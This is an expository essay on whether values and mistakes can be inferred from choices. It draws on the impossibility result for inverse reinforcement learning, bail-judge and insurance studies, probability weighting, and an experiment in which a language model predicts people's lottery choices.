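When someone buys drug insurance, each menu of plans is a situation and each purchase is an action. The reward function corresponds to welfare utility, and the planner represents whatever makes the buyer's choices depart from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the buyer would do with every possible menu. Even so, her behaviour doesn't exclude a single reward function, because for any policy and any reward function some planner turns one into the other. Their proof, which they call trivial, is to pick a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. They also describe three degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour:

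- She wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks what she wants least.

Nobody would believe these accounts of a person, but some rival accounts of an insurance purchase are believable. Take the woman who bought plan A ($300 premium, $700 expected out-of-pocket cost) over plan B ($400 for each), and who always chooses as if a dollar of premium weighed five times as much as a dollar of pharmacy bills:

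| How she chooses | What she wants | Effect of moving her from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Low costs, but she minds premiums five times as much as pharmacy bills | $40 worse |
| Counts only a fifth of her pharmacy bills | To pay as little as possible in total | $200 better |
| By reflex | Nothing | None |
| Counts only a fifth of her pharmacy bills, then picks the plan she likes least | To pay as much as possible in total | $200 worse |

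The rational woman who strongly prefers low premiums ranks plans by five times the premium plus the pharmacy bills, while the woman who misjudges later costs ranks them by the premium plus a fifth of the pharmacy bills. The second total is always a fifth of the first, so the two women choose the same plan from any set.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward changes neither the choices nor which plan is best. Two reward functions that imply the same choices from one menu may imply different choices from another, whereas the rows of the table imply the same choices from every menu.

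An adviser who gets the reward function wrong can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an adviser who doesn't know the reward function does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose he must pick A or B for someone whose reward from each could be anything from −1 to 1. If he picks A, her reward may be −1 for A and 1 for B, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better.

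### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, overcomes many similar impossibility results in machine learning, so perhaps the simplest planner and reward function are the true ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

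Any pair that fits the buyer's behaviour also contains a description of it, since a program can apply the planner to the reward function and print the result. If this takes $c_1$ extra characters of code, then

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

Conversely, a program that describes her behaviour needs only a little more code to add that she acts by reflex and wants nothing. If $p_\pi$ is the reflex planner and the addition takes $c_2$ characters,

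$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

So the reflex account is almost as simple as the simplest account that fits, and the same argument applies to the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so whatever the true pair is, there is an almost equally simple one in which she has the opposite wishes.

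Choosing the simplest account doesn't help the analyst decide between the believable ones either. The analyst can attribute the number five in the buyer's behaviour to the buyer's wishes or to the buyer's errors, and the program that describes the buyer is about equally long either way.

The constants depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which these basic steps are short. They also argue that the same problem arises if the measure of simplicity counts a program's running time.

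They conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. But the main argument doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the reasonable account is as simple as any other, its opposite is about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes them.

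The argument also leaves out how a program computes its output. The shortest program that produces the buyer's behaviour may first compute what she wants and then distort it. The reflex account would then contain her real wishes inside its planner, and someone who could read the program might find them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't exclude this possibility, because it concerns what an analyst can infer from behaviour alone.

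### What the result excludes

Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out inferring values without normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't supply. They call this "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions will make it possible to infer the rest from data. People often agree about what someone else wants and where she went wrong. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must already share such assumptions. Agreement doesn't make the assumptions right, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently.

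Restrictions on preferences are normative assumptions of this kind. If the analyst assumes that the buyer wants to pay as little as possible in total, only the second row of the table remains possible. But a woman who wants the same thing and exaggerates premiums fivefold, a case not in the table, also buys the same plans. To put a dollar value on quality, the analyst therefore also needs an assumption about the mistakes people make.

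Ordinary revealed preference also makes a normative assumption, that people plan perfectly. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that even this assumption isn't enough to infer welfare from choices. In their extreme example, a woman always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option. Her utility depends on the menu as well as on what she picks from it, and her choices can't reveal how she feels about having no choice. The same problem arises in less absurd cases. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or may share only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. A Medicare enrollee's purchase doesn't reveal whether she was glad to have 40 plans to compare. Every method of inferring welfare from choices therefore needs some assumption that choices can't test, though some of these assumptions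 are much easier to believe than others.

### A bet on a coin

In another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a woman bets on a fair coin, and a very mild assumption is enough to reveal both a mistake and a preference. The bet (x, y) pays $x on heads and $y on tails.

- After three heads in a row, she takes (85, 120) over (120, 90).
- After three tails in a row, she takes (120, 85) over (90, 120).
- Before any flips, she takes the bet she rejected in each case.

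If she prefers more money to less, and values it the same whichever way the coin lands, then after three heads she turned down a better bet. The coin is fair, so (120, 90) gives her the same chances as (90, 120), which pays more than (85, 120) on heads and the same on tails. The natural explanation is then the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

Her other choices become informative once the analyst knows about this error. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image choice. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she expects, so she must like oranges more than apples.

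The analyst can also judge which bets are good for her. Suppose a new coin offers slightly worse bets, (120, 89) and (84, 120). She would take the first, which pays $104.50 on average, while the bet she takes on the old coin pays $102.50. So she is better off with the new coin, even though she might choose the old one if asked.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, turn the idea into a general method. The analyst makes an assumption about preferences that lets bets reveal beliefs, compares the beliefs with the facts, and looks for a theory of the error that also explains choices elsewhere. To measure a belief, he can draw a number $r$ between 0 and 1 at random and offer two tickets. One wins $1 with probability $1-r$ if the event happens, and the other wins $1 with probability $r$ if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability of $b$ should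 take the first ticket if

$$b(1-r) > (1-b)r,$$

which simplifies to $b > r$. The value of $r$ at which she changes tickets is therefore her belief.

A researcher could sell buyers of plan A such tickets, which would pay out if the buyer's pharmacy bills exceed $500. If buyers typically put the chance at 20 percent and half of them exceed $500, they have misjudged their bills. The assumption is less secure here than with a coin, because money may be worth more to people in a year when they are ill. But this would make them more willing to bet on high bills, so a low estimate would still be evidence of neglect.

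A sceptic can insist that the woman with the coin enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a rational model can always reproduce the behaviour. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it also helps explain her other choices, such as those about fruit. Simplicity alone could not justify that preference, since the account in which she acts by reflex is simple too. Simplicity helps only once the analyst has assumed that she wants ordinary things, such as money and fruit, for ordinary reasons.

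### Judges in New York

The assumption about the coin is an exclusion restriction, meaning that some observable fact may affect what a person believes but not what she wants. Another is the assumption that a plan's deductible doesn't matter to her once its cost is included in the total. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows what an exclusion restriction can achieve with real decisions by New York City judges about whether to release defendants before trial.

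Under the city's system, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose a judge releases a man who has missed many court dates. She may have misjudged the risk, she may think that detention would be especially bad for him, or something she saw in the courtroom may have reassured her. The records don't show which of these explains her decision, and they can't show whether the people she detained would have come to court.

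Rambachan proves that an exclusion restriction alone may not be enough to identify a judge's mistakes. If the missing outcomes could be anything, the judge's private information might have been perfect, and no decision can count as a mistake. If every recorded characteristic may affect her values, those values can explain almost any pattern of decisions. He therefore assumes that a few characteristics, such as race and age, may affect a judge's values in any way, but that the rest of the record affects only her beliefs about risk. He also assumes that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges limit how risky a strict judge's detainees could have been.

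To illustrate the limit, suppose lenient judges release 95 percent of young defendants with clean records, and 10 percent of the whole group go free and miss court. Even if everyone they detained would also have missed court, at most 15 percent of the group would miss court if all were released. A strict judge sees the same mix of people and releases 60 percent of them, and 5 percent of the group go free and miss court. So at most another 10 percent of the group are people she detained who would have missed court. Since she detained 40 percent, at most a quarter of her detainees would have missed court.

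Now suppose that 40 percent of the young defendants with bad records whom she releases miss court. A judge who weighs the risk of a missed court date against the harm of detention releases people below some threshold of risk and detains people above it. If her beliefs are accurate, the average risk must be at or below the threshold among those she releases, and at or above it among those she detains. Her threshold would then have to be at least 40 percent and at most 25 percent, which is impossible. Detaining some of the people with bad records and releasing the same number with clean ones would have reduced missed court dates without increasing the number of people detained.

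In general, among defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect her values, her decisions must satisfy

$$\max_x \mu_1(x) \le \min_x \bar\mu_0(x),$$

where $\mu_1(x)$ is the share of released defendants with record $x$ who miss court, and $\bar\mu_0(x)$ is the highest possible share among those she detained.

Decisions that pass the test also narrow the judge's values to a range, which is much more than they could do without the restriction. If the left side is 20 percent and the right side is 35 percent, her threshold lies between them. At a threshold of $t$, she regards one missed court date as equally bad as $(1-t)/t$ needless detentions, so for her the number of detentions is between about two and four.

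Rambachan tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases from 2008 to 2013, a total of 243,118. Sorting defendants by every recorded detail would have left only about four cases of each type across the whole sample, so he used machine learning to predict their risk and divided them into ten risk groups. The last column of the table corrects for the chance that some of the 25 judges would fail by bad luck:

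| What may affect a judge's values | Judges who fail | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

If the assumptions hold, at least five of the 25 judges therefore made systematic mistakes. The published version, Rambachan (2024), also reports at least 20 percent. More judges fail the test when it allows the seriousness of the charge to affect their values, which is odd because this should make the test easier to pass. This is probably because Rambachan formed the risk groups separately for each version of the test, so the versions don't compare exactly the same groups.

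Wherever the data were informative, the judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Suppose the odds of missing court are 4 to 1 for one defendant and 1 to 4 for another, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who estimates them at 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 sees only a fourfold difference. The largest violations all involved the riskiest or safest fifth of defendants.

Rambachan also simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm. Replacing only their decisions about the riskiest and safest defendants never lowered his cautious measure of social welfare, and it raised that measure by up to 20 percent. Replacing all their decisions lowered it by up to 25 percent under some assumptions about how bad a needless detention is, perhaps because the judges had useful information about defendants between those extremes.

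The test can't distinguish inaccurate beliefs from a false exclusion restriction. A judge who thinks detention does special harm to people with long records could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. Rambachan says researchers can defend the restriction by following established practice, by appealing to legal or social norms about what a judge's values should depend on, or by reporting results under several restrictions. The appeal to norms is a good defence if the aim is to hold judges to the law, but it doesn't show what judges value. A similar restriction in Medicare would be that brand affects only what buyers expect to pay, and the analysts disagree about whether that is true.

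### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, doubt that there are hidden preferences to identify. They argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to remove the distortion. But psychology explains choices by how people notice, remember and compare things. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that beneath these processes there is a second decision-maker with more consistent preferences.

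Infante and colleagues discuss a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever she sees first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the example famous, want to help people choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues ask why there would be a single option that the customer would choose under those conditions. Seeing the cake first may make her feel like cake. She needn't have made any error in reasoning, so greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily stop the cake's position from affecting her choice.

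The woman in the earlier example buys plan A from a list sorted by premium and plan B from a list sorted by total cost. If she understood the costs both times, there may also be no fact about which plan she really prefers. This possibility doesn't affect the ranking in Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), which doesn't presuppose "true preferences". Abaluck and Gruber's welfare utility is more vulnerable to the critique because it ranks every plan. They could reply that equal weighting is a standard for judging plans, not a claim about her mind. That would answer the critique, but the verdict that B is better would then come mostly from the standard rather than from her choices.

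*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, makes a related case against building AI systems to infer and satisfy human preferences. It treats preferences as products of more basic values and reasons, which may have no common scale. For example, a woman may value both her savings and her loyalty to the local pharmacist without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other. A utility function fitted to her choices would imply such a rate anyway. The paper proposes instead holding AI systems to standards that suit their roles and that the people they affect could accept. An AI insurance adviser could meet such a standard by explaining a client's pharmacy bills clearly, whether or not the client has a utility function. The usual method of training on human feedback, by contrast, assumes a shared intuition that statistics can recover, according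 to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

### Errors that need no inner agent

Some mistakes don't depend on people having a complete set of preferences. If the buyer misreads plan A's premium as $30, her belief is false whatever she wants. To conclude that the misreading could hurt her, the analyst only needs to assume that she would rather pay less for the same thing, not that she has a consistent attitude to risk or a ranking of all 40 plans. The same is true of the woman who turned down a better bet on the coin.

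Kőszegi and Rabin describe a less clear-cut case, an experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, that they would receive at a set time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, even though both groups were pricing the same dose for the same future situation. The addicts who were not craving the drug seem to have failed to foresee how much they would want it. An analyst can identify this error by comparing their forecast with their later craving, without assuming an inner agent. But an accurate forecast would not settle whether an addict's calm judgement or her craving should decide how much of the drug she gets.

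An analyst can also call the neglect of pharmacy bills a mistake without assuming an inner agent if the buyer doesn't know what she will pay. If she does know and still gives the premium more weight when she chooses, then to call that a mistake the analyst needs a standard that doesn't come from her beliefs.

### Evidence for and against each doubt

Evidence about how people reach their decisions might help to identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Two opposite wishes could explain her call. Perhaps she wants to win money and judged from the cards that her hand was probably better. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judged from his confidence that he would win. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on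 Bob's behaviour, money would be the better explanation.

A website's logs could provide similar evidence about insurance. If a buyer of plan A never opened the page that estimated her pharmacy bills, she may not have considered those bills, or she may have skipped the page because she didn't care about them. Asking her to bet on the size of her bills would help distinguish these explanations, but the researcher would still have to assume that the bet reflects what she believed when she bought the plan.

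The doubt about whether people have settled values depends more on what they do when they discover that their choices conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which axioms, or general rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to do so, which means their inconsistent choices were mistakes by their own standards as well as by economists' standards.

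But people may form a new preference when they resolve a conflict, instead of discovering an old one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after an experimenter argued for one of the answers, so how people resolve a conflict can depend on whom they have just talked to.

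The revised preferences would be stronger evidence of a stable value if they predicted later choices. Suppose researchers explain both kinds of cost to the buyer, watch her choose from several menus and estimate that she would pay $60 a year for better customer service. If that figure also predicts what she buys next year from a new menu with the options in a different order, the researchers have probably found a stable value. If the figure changes with every menu even though she understands each one, an average would reflect the menus at least as much as it reflects her.

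## Whether neglect of variance is a mistake or a taste

An attitude to risk is harder to correct than a misjudged cost, because it can be stable and still differ from one person to the next. If a buyer weighs premiums five times as heavily as pharmacy bills, an analyst who thinks she is wrong can say that the right ratio is one to one, because a dollar is worth the same to her whichever bill it pays. But if she pays almost nothing to make her bills more predictable, the analyst has no correct figure to compare that amount with. In the mean-variance formula, $\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2$, $\gamma$ is higher for more cautious people, and a cautious person and a bold one may both be choosing well.

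Someone who would pay only a hundredth of a cent to avoid a large risk satisfies Abaluck and Gruber's restriction that buyers should dislike variance, but she behaves just like someone who ignores risk. An analyst who wants to call her choice a mistake has to decide how much she should dislike risk.

### How private information changes the estimate

The Medicare purchases are also a poor guide to how much buyers mind a bad year. Abaluck and Gruber measured a plan's risk by the spread of bills among 200 people with similar records from 2005, which is right for a buyer who knows nothing more about 2006 than those records imply. A woman who learns that she has cancer just before choosing a plan can foresee much of her spending, so she faces less uncertainty than that spread implies.

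To find out how much people knew, Abaluck and Gruber checked whether their choices responded to the part of their 2006 costs that the 2005 records could not predict. The choices reflected about 58 percent of it. Abaluck and Gruber then added this private information to the model, reduced the variance to match, and re-estimated everything on a smaller sample. They report the results as a risk index, which is $\gamma$ multiplied by a million:

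| Model | People | Risk index | Value of eliminating a $500 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95,742 | 1 | about $0.10 |
| Original | 15,001 | 31 | $4 |
| With private information | 15,001 | 229 | $29 |

The index rises because less risk now has to account for the same behaviour. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $10 more for a plan that lowers her measured variance by 100,000. Setting $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma \times 100{,}000$ equal to 10 gives a $\gamma$ of 0.0002. If she could foresee 58 percent of that variance, the plan removes only 42,000 of real uncertainty, so her $\gamma$ is 0.00048. On this simple reading, the adjustment multiplies the index by 2.4, from 31 to about 74. The rest of the increase must come from changes in the other estimates.

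An index of 229 indicates ordinary caution. Abaluck and Gruber found similar values for simulated buyers with $17,000 of wealth and a coefficient of relative risk aversion ($\gamma$ times wealth) of 3. But the estimate is imprecise. The standard error of the variance coefficient implies a range from about 75 to 380, and the index had already risen from 1 to 31 when they switched to the smaller sample but kept the same model.

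The private-information estimates also fit a different explanation, in which buyers correctly weigh the costs they notice and overlook the rest. Under that assumption, people know less about their future bills, and the risk coefficient becomes very small again. We can't tell from their purchases whether Medicare enrollees foresaw most of their bills and are normally cautious, or ignored them and are almost indifferent to risk.

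### Why the welfare loss barely moves

This uncertainty hardly affects the estimated welfare loss, which is 27 percent of costs with the original estimate of $\gamma$ and 27.6 percent with a $\gamma$ of 0.0003. Risk contributes to a buyer's loss through the difference in variance between the plan she bought and the best plan available to her:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\left(\sigma^2_{\text{bought}} - \sigma^2_{\text{best}}\right).$$

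If both plans are about equally risky, this term is small for any reasonable $\gamma$. With average spending of $953, the increase of 0.6 percentage points comes to less than $6 a year. A gap of that size would arise if costs had a standard deviation of $500 under the plans people bought and $460 under the best ones.

An analyst of the 2006 Medicare market can therefore say that people overspent without deciding how cautious they should have been, because the cheapest plans in that market happened to be about as safe as the plans people bought. Suppose instead that a safe plan costs exactly $1,000 and a risky one costs $980 on average, with a standard deviation of $500. For a client with a risk index of 31, the risky plan is as bad as a certain cost of $984, so it is the better choice. For a client with an index of 229, it is as bad as a certain cost of $1,009, so the safe plan is better.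 An adviser would have to know the client's index to recommend the right plan.

### Homeowners who pay too much for safety

In other insurance markets, people seem to be far too cautious. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied the deductibles that people chose for home insurance. Most chose low deductibles and paid well above the expected value of the extra cover. When he fitted a standard model of risk aversion to these choices, the coefficients of relative risk aversion were implausibly large. They were in the hundreds, while Abaluck and Gruber use 3 to represent ordinary caution.

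*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2012) reports the same pattern among 4,170 households that bought both home and car insurance from one large American company. The average household had an 8.4 percent chance of making a home claim in a given year, so lowering its deductible from $1,000 to $500 had an expected benefit of about $42 (0.084 × $500). The company charged an average of $74 for this. Lowering the deductible further to $250 cost another $56, for an expected benefit of about $21. More than four in five households still chose a home deductible of $500 or less, and three in ten chose $250 or less.

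When Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households judge probabilities correctly, they estimated a $\gamma$ of 0.0129, which is 56 times the highest of the three Medicare estimates. With the exponential utility function from the Medicare study, a person with this $\gamma$ would refuse any coin toss that could cost her $54, even if heads paid a million dollars, because the most she would risk on tails is $\ln 2/\gamma$. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so this kind of risk aversion can't be the whole reason people buy low deductibles.

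Homeowners are not consistently overcautious either. Besides a deductible, an insurance policy has a coverage limit, which is the most the insurer will pay for a loss (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). According to Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder, in *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, three-quarters of American homeowners are confident that their policy would fully replace their house, yet survivors of natural disasters have complained for decades that they lacked the cover to rebuild. A risk-averse person should instead insure the house before worrying about the first $500, since the cost of risk grows with the square of the loss. Homeowners who wrongly believe they have full cover have made a mistake whatever their attitude to risk.

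Medicare enrollees also overpaid for coverage in the gap, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to risk. They may not have worked out which plan would make their bills most predictable. If so, the near-zero weight on variance reflects their failure to do that calculation and is weak evidence of how much risk they like.

### Distorted probabilities

In *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues write that people's attitudes to risk can differ for only two reasons in expected utility theory. Additional wealth may lose value faster for some people than for others, or people may hold different beliefs about the odds. To explain how households choose deductibles, the team allows for a third reason, that households may act as if the probability of a claim, $\mu$, were some other number, $\Omega(\mu)$.

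A single choice can't separate a distorted probability from ordinary risk aversion, but a menu with several deductibles can. Take a household with a 5 percent chance of a claim that would pay up to $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500:

| Possible explanation | Most it would pay to go from $500 to $250 |
|---|---|
| No risk aversion, but it treats 5 percent as 10 percent | $25.00 |
| Correct probability, with a $\gamma$ of 0.00222 | $18.61 |

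A household that only distorts the probability of a loss values every dollar of cover equally, so half the cover is worth half as much to it. A risk-averse household minds the last dollars of a large loss most, so it pays relatively more for the cover that removes them.

Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that households act as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were 8 percent, a 5 percent chance were 11 percent and a 10 percent chance were 16 percent. Once the model includes these distortions, the estimate of $\gamma$ falls to 0.00064, a twentieth of its earlier value. Most of the apparent caution therefore comes from overweighting small probabilities.

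Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, can't explain these figures by itself. In the version that best suits insurance, people measure a loss against what they expected, and the distorted probability is

$$\Omega(\mu) = \mu + \Lambda\mu(1-\mu),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the strength of the loss aversion. Turning 2 percent into 8 percent requires a $\Lambda$ of about 3.1, but turning 10 percent into 16 percent requires only about 0.7. No single value fits both.

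### The same purchase from a mistake or a taste

Households may act as if 2 percent were 8 percent because they believe it is 8 percent. Or they may know that it is 2 percent and give it extra weight, as they might if a small chance of disaster worries them more than its size would suggest. Economists call this probability weighting. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, show that the two explanations are indistinguishable in most data on insurance. When there is only one possible loss, both lead to the formula

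$$U = \omega\,u(W - p - d) + (1-\omega)\,u(W - p),$$

where $p$ is the premium, $d$ is the deductible and $\omega$ is either the mistaken probability or the weight. Since $\omega$ plays the same role in both cases, no set of deductible choices can show which it is.

For example, suppose that Ruth and Helen each have a 3 percent chance of a claim, and that both act as if it were 7 percent. Their insurer charges $30 to lower the deductible by $500. To keep the sums simple, assume that neither is otherwise risk-averse:

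| | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim, as she sees it | 7% | 3% |
| Weight she gives it | 7% | 7% |
| Most she would pay for the lower deductible | $35 | $35 |
| Most she would pay after learning the true chance | $15 | $35 |

Both women buy the lower deductible. Ruth pays $30 for something worth $15 to her, and telling her the true probability would stop her from doing it again. Helen already knows the probability. If her extra weight on it is a legitimate taste, she gains $5, but if it is an error, she loses $15 like Ruth. The right policy, such as offering information or restricting low deductibles, depends on a difference that the purchases don't reveal.

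Barseghyan and colleagues propose looking at people who insure against two losses. In rank-dependent utility, the usual theory of probability weighting, people give extra weight to the worst outcome, so the weight on a loss depends on how it ranks. Suppose Helen has a 5 percent chance of a claim on her house and the same chance of a claim on her car, and ignores the chance of both happening. With the weighting function Barseghyan and colleagues use, the claim with the larger deductible gets a weight of 11 percent and the other gets 4 percent. If she raises the deductible on the house above the one on the car, the weight on a house claim jumps from 4 to 11 percent, so she will tend to choose equal deductibles. Ruth doesn't have this reason to keep them equal, because her mistaken belief about each claim is the same whatever deductible she picks.

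To test the idea, they simulated 5,000 buyers choosing among four deductibles for each of two losses. The correlation between the two deductibles was 0.05 among buyers with mistaken beliefs and 0.70 among buyers with rank-dependent weights. The mistaken-belief model that best fitted the second group's choices produced a correlation of only 0.03, so enough real data could in principle distinguish the two explanations.

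Real buyers may be harder to classify. Someone might choose $500 for both policies because it is a familiar number or because an agent suggested it, and that choice would look like probability weighting. The test also assumes that people consider the two policies together. Barseghyan and colleagues, in their study of the 4,170 households, assumed instead that a household chooses each deductible in isolation. If that is how people choose, Helen's deductibles will be no more similar than Ruth's, and the test will wrongly suggest that she misjudges the odds.

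Experiments avoid the problem by telling participants the odds. Someone who knows that an event has a 3 percent chance and still treats it as 7 percent has no mistaken belief about the odds. Many such experiments have found probability weighting. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2019) measured it with real-money lotteries in a representative survey of households. On average, people overweighted unlikely extreme outcomes, and those who did so most tended to hold poorly diversified portfolios and stocks that resembled lottery tickets. The paper concludes that these choices reflect preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or finance.

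This is good evidence that people like Helen exist. It doesn't settle whether an adviser should accept her weights, because a person can understand a probability and still react to it in a way she would reject on reflection.

### Whether an adviser should remove the weights

In decision analysis, an analyst asks a client about simple gambles, infers her utilities from the answers and uses them to advise her on a harder decision, such as whether to have an operation. Analysts usually assume expected utility at both stages. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker argued for removing the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion. They proposed using prospect theory, which includes both, to interpret the client's answers, and then using expected utility to advise her.

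Suppose a client refuses a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. An analyst who assumes expected utility will conclude that additional money quickly loses its value for her, and will advise her to be cautious about every risk. But if she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a common estimate, the $100 loss counts as much as a $225 gain. That is enough to explain her refusal, even if her utility for money is nearly linear, as it may be. An analyst who corrects for this would advise her to take the bet if she can afford to lose. By the same reasoning, an adviser would tell both Ruth and Helen to keep the higher deductible.

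Their main evidence was that different ways of asking about gambles, which should have produced the same utilities, did so only after they applied the corrections. This suggests that the corrections remove an effect of how the question is asked. But they relied on average estimates of the distortions, and preferred to resolve a client's inconsistencies by talking to her when possible. An average correction could easily be wrong for an individual. If a woman wants a low deductible because she has no savings, an adviser who attributes her choice to probability weighting and corrects for it will disregard a good reason for insuring.

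The economist Glenn Harrison argues instead that an analyst should judge insurance by the buyer's own attitude to risk, even if that attitude includes probability weighting. In a 2016 experiment, he and Jia Min Ng estimated people's risk preferences from choices between lotteries, then offered them insurance against losses with known probabilities. They used those preferences to calculate how much each policy was worth to each person. Many people bought policies worth less to them than the premium, or turned down policies worth more.

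Harrison's approach can therefore identify mistakes without assuming that everyone should follow expected utility. If Helen's lottery choices show that she treats 3 percent as 7 percent, buying the lower deductible for $30 is good for her and buying it for $40 is a mistake. The approach depends on her having the same attitude to risk when she chooses lotteries and when she buys insurance. This is a strong assumption, since a single attitude to risk often can't explain a household's choices across different kinds of insurance.

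The best argument for removing the weights is that they can lead a person to abandon her own plans. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. These preferences together violate expected utility theory, because the second pair of gambles is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Suppose that someone with these preferences has a 25 percent chance of getting to choose between the first pair, and otherwise gets nothing. She will plan to take the gamble on $40, since that gives her a 20 percent chance of $40 overall rather than a 25 percent chance of $30. If she gets to choose, she will abandon that plan and take the certain $30.

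She might answer that certainty is worth something to her, or that she would stick to her plan. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised choices that broke rules they had endorsed, which suggests a way to decide. If Helen changes her mind when she sees the conflict, her adviser has good reason to remove the extra weight. If she understands the conflict and keeps her choices, removing it would impose the adviser's attitude to risk on her, and it would be a weak justification that many theorists share that attitude.

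### Teaching a language model someone's attitude to risk

Developers face the same decision when they build AI systems to choose on someone's behalf. A system can copy a person's attitude to risk from her past choices, or it can try to correct that attitude. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well a language model can copy it. They asked people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted what each person would choose from 13 new pairs, once from her earlier choices and once from her instructions. The predictions could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write good instructions.

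The final sample had 267 people. The model correctly predicted 65 percent of their later choices with no information about the person, 71 percent from the person's instructions, and 74 percent from the person's earlier choices. Two well-selected earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions.

The instructions did worse mainly because people wrote them badly. When the model wrote instructions from a person's choices, predictions based on them were 73 percent accurate. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56 percent picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

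The score in this experiment is the share of a person's choices that the model predicts, so a model scores higher by copying that person's inconsistencies. Some questions tested for reversals like the one with $30 and $40, and three-quarters of people showed at least one in the first set of choices. An adviser who followed expected utility would have to disagree with one of the two choices in every reversal and would lose points, even if the person would welcome the advice. Ellis and Huang present the score as a measure of how well people communicate their preferences, and they acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose.

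In practice, copying people's inconsistencies improved predictions only slightly. A standard expected utility model, fitted to each person's first 13 choices, predicted 75 percent of the later ones, about as many as Claude did. This model can represent a systematic reversal only as random error. A developer could therefore have given each person a consistent agent with their own level of risk aversion, without losing predictive accuracy.

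Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions from a person's written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for predictions from their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more complicated preferences find them harder to describe. But people may also write down the rule they would like to follow and then break it, in which case the instructions predict their choices less accurately but may be a better guide to their values.

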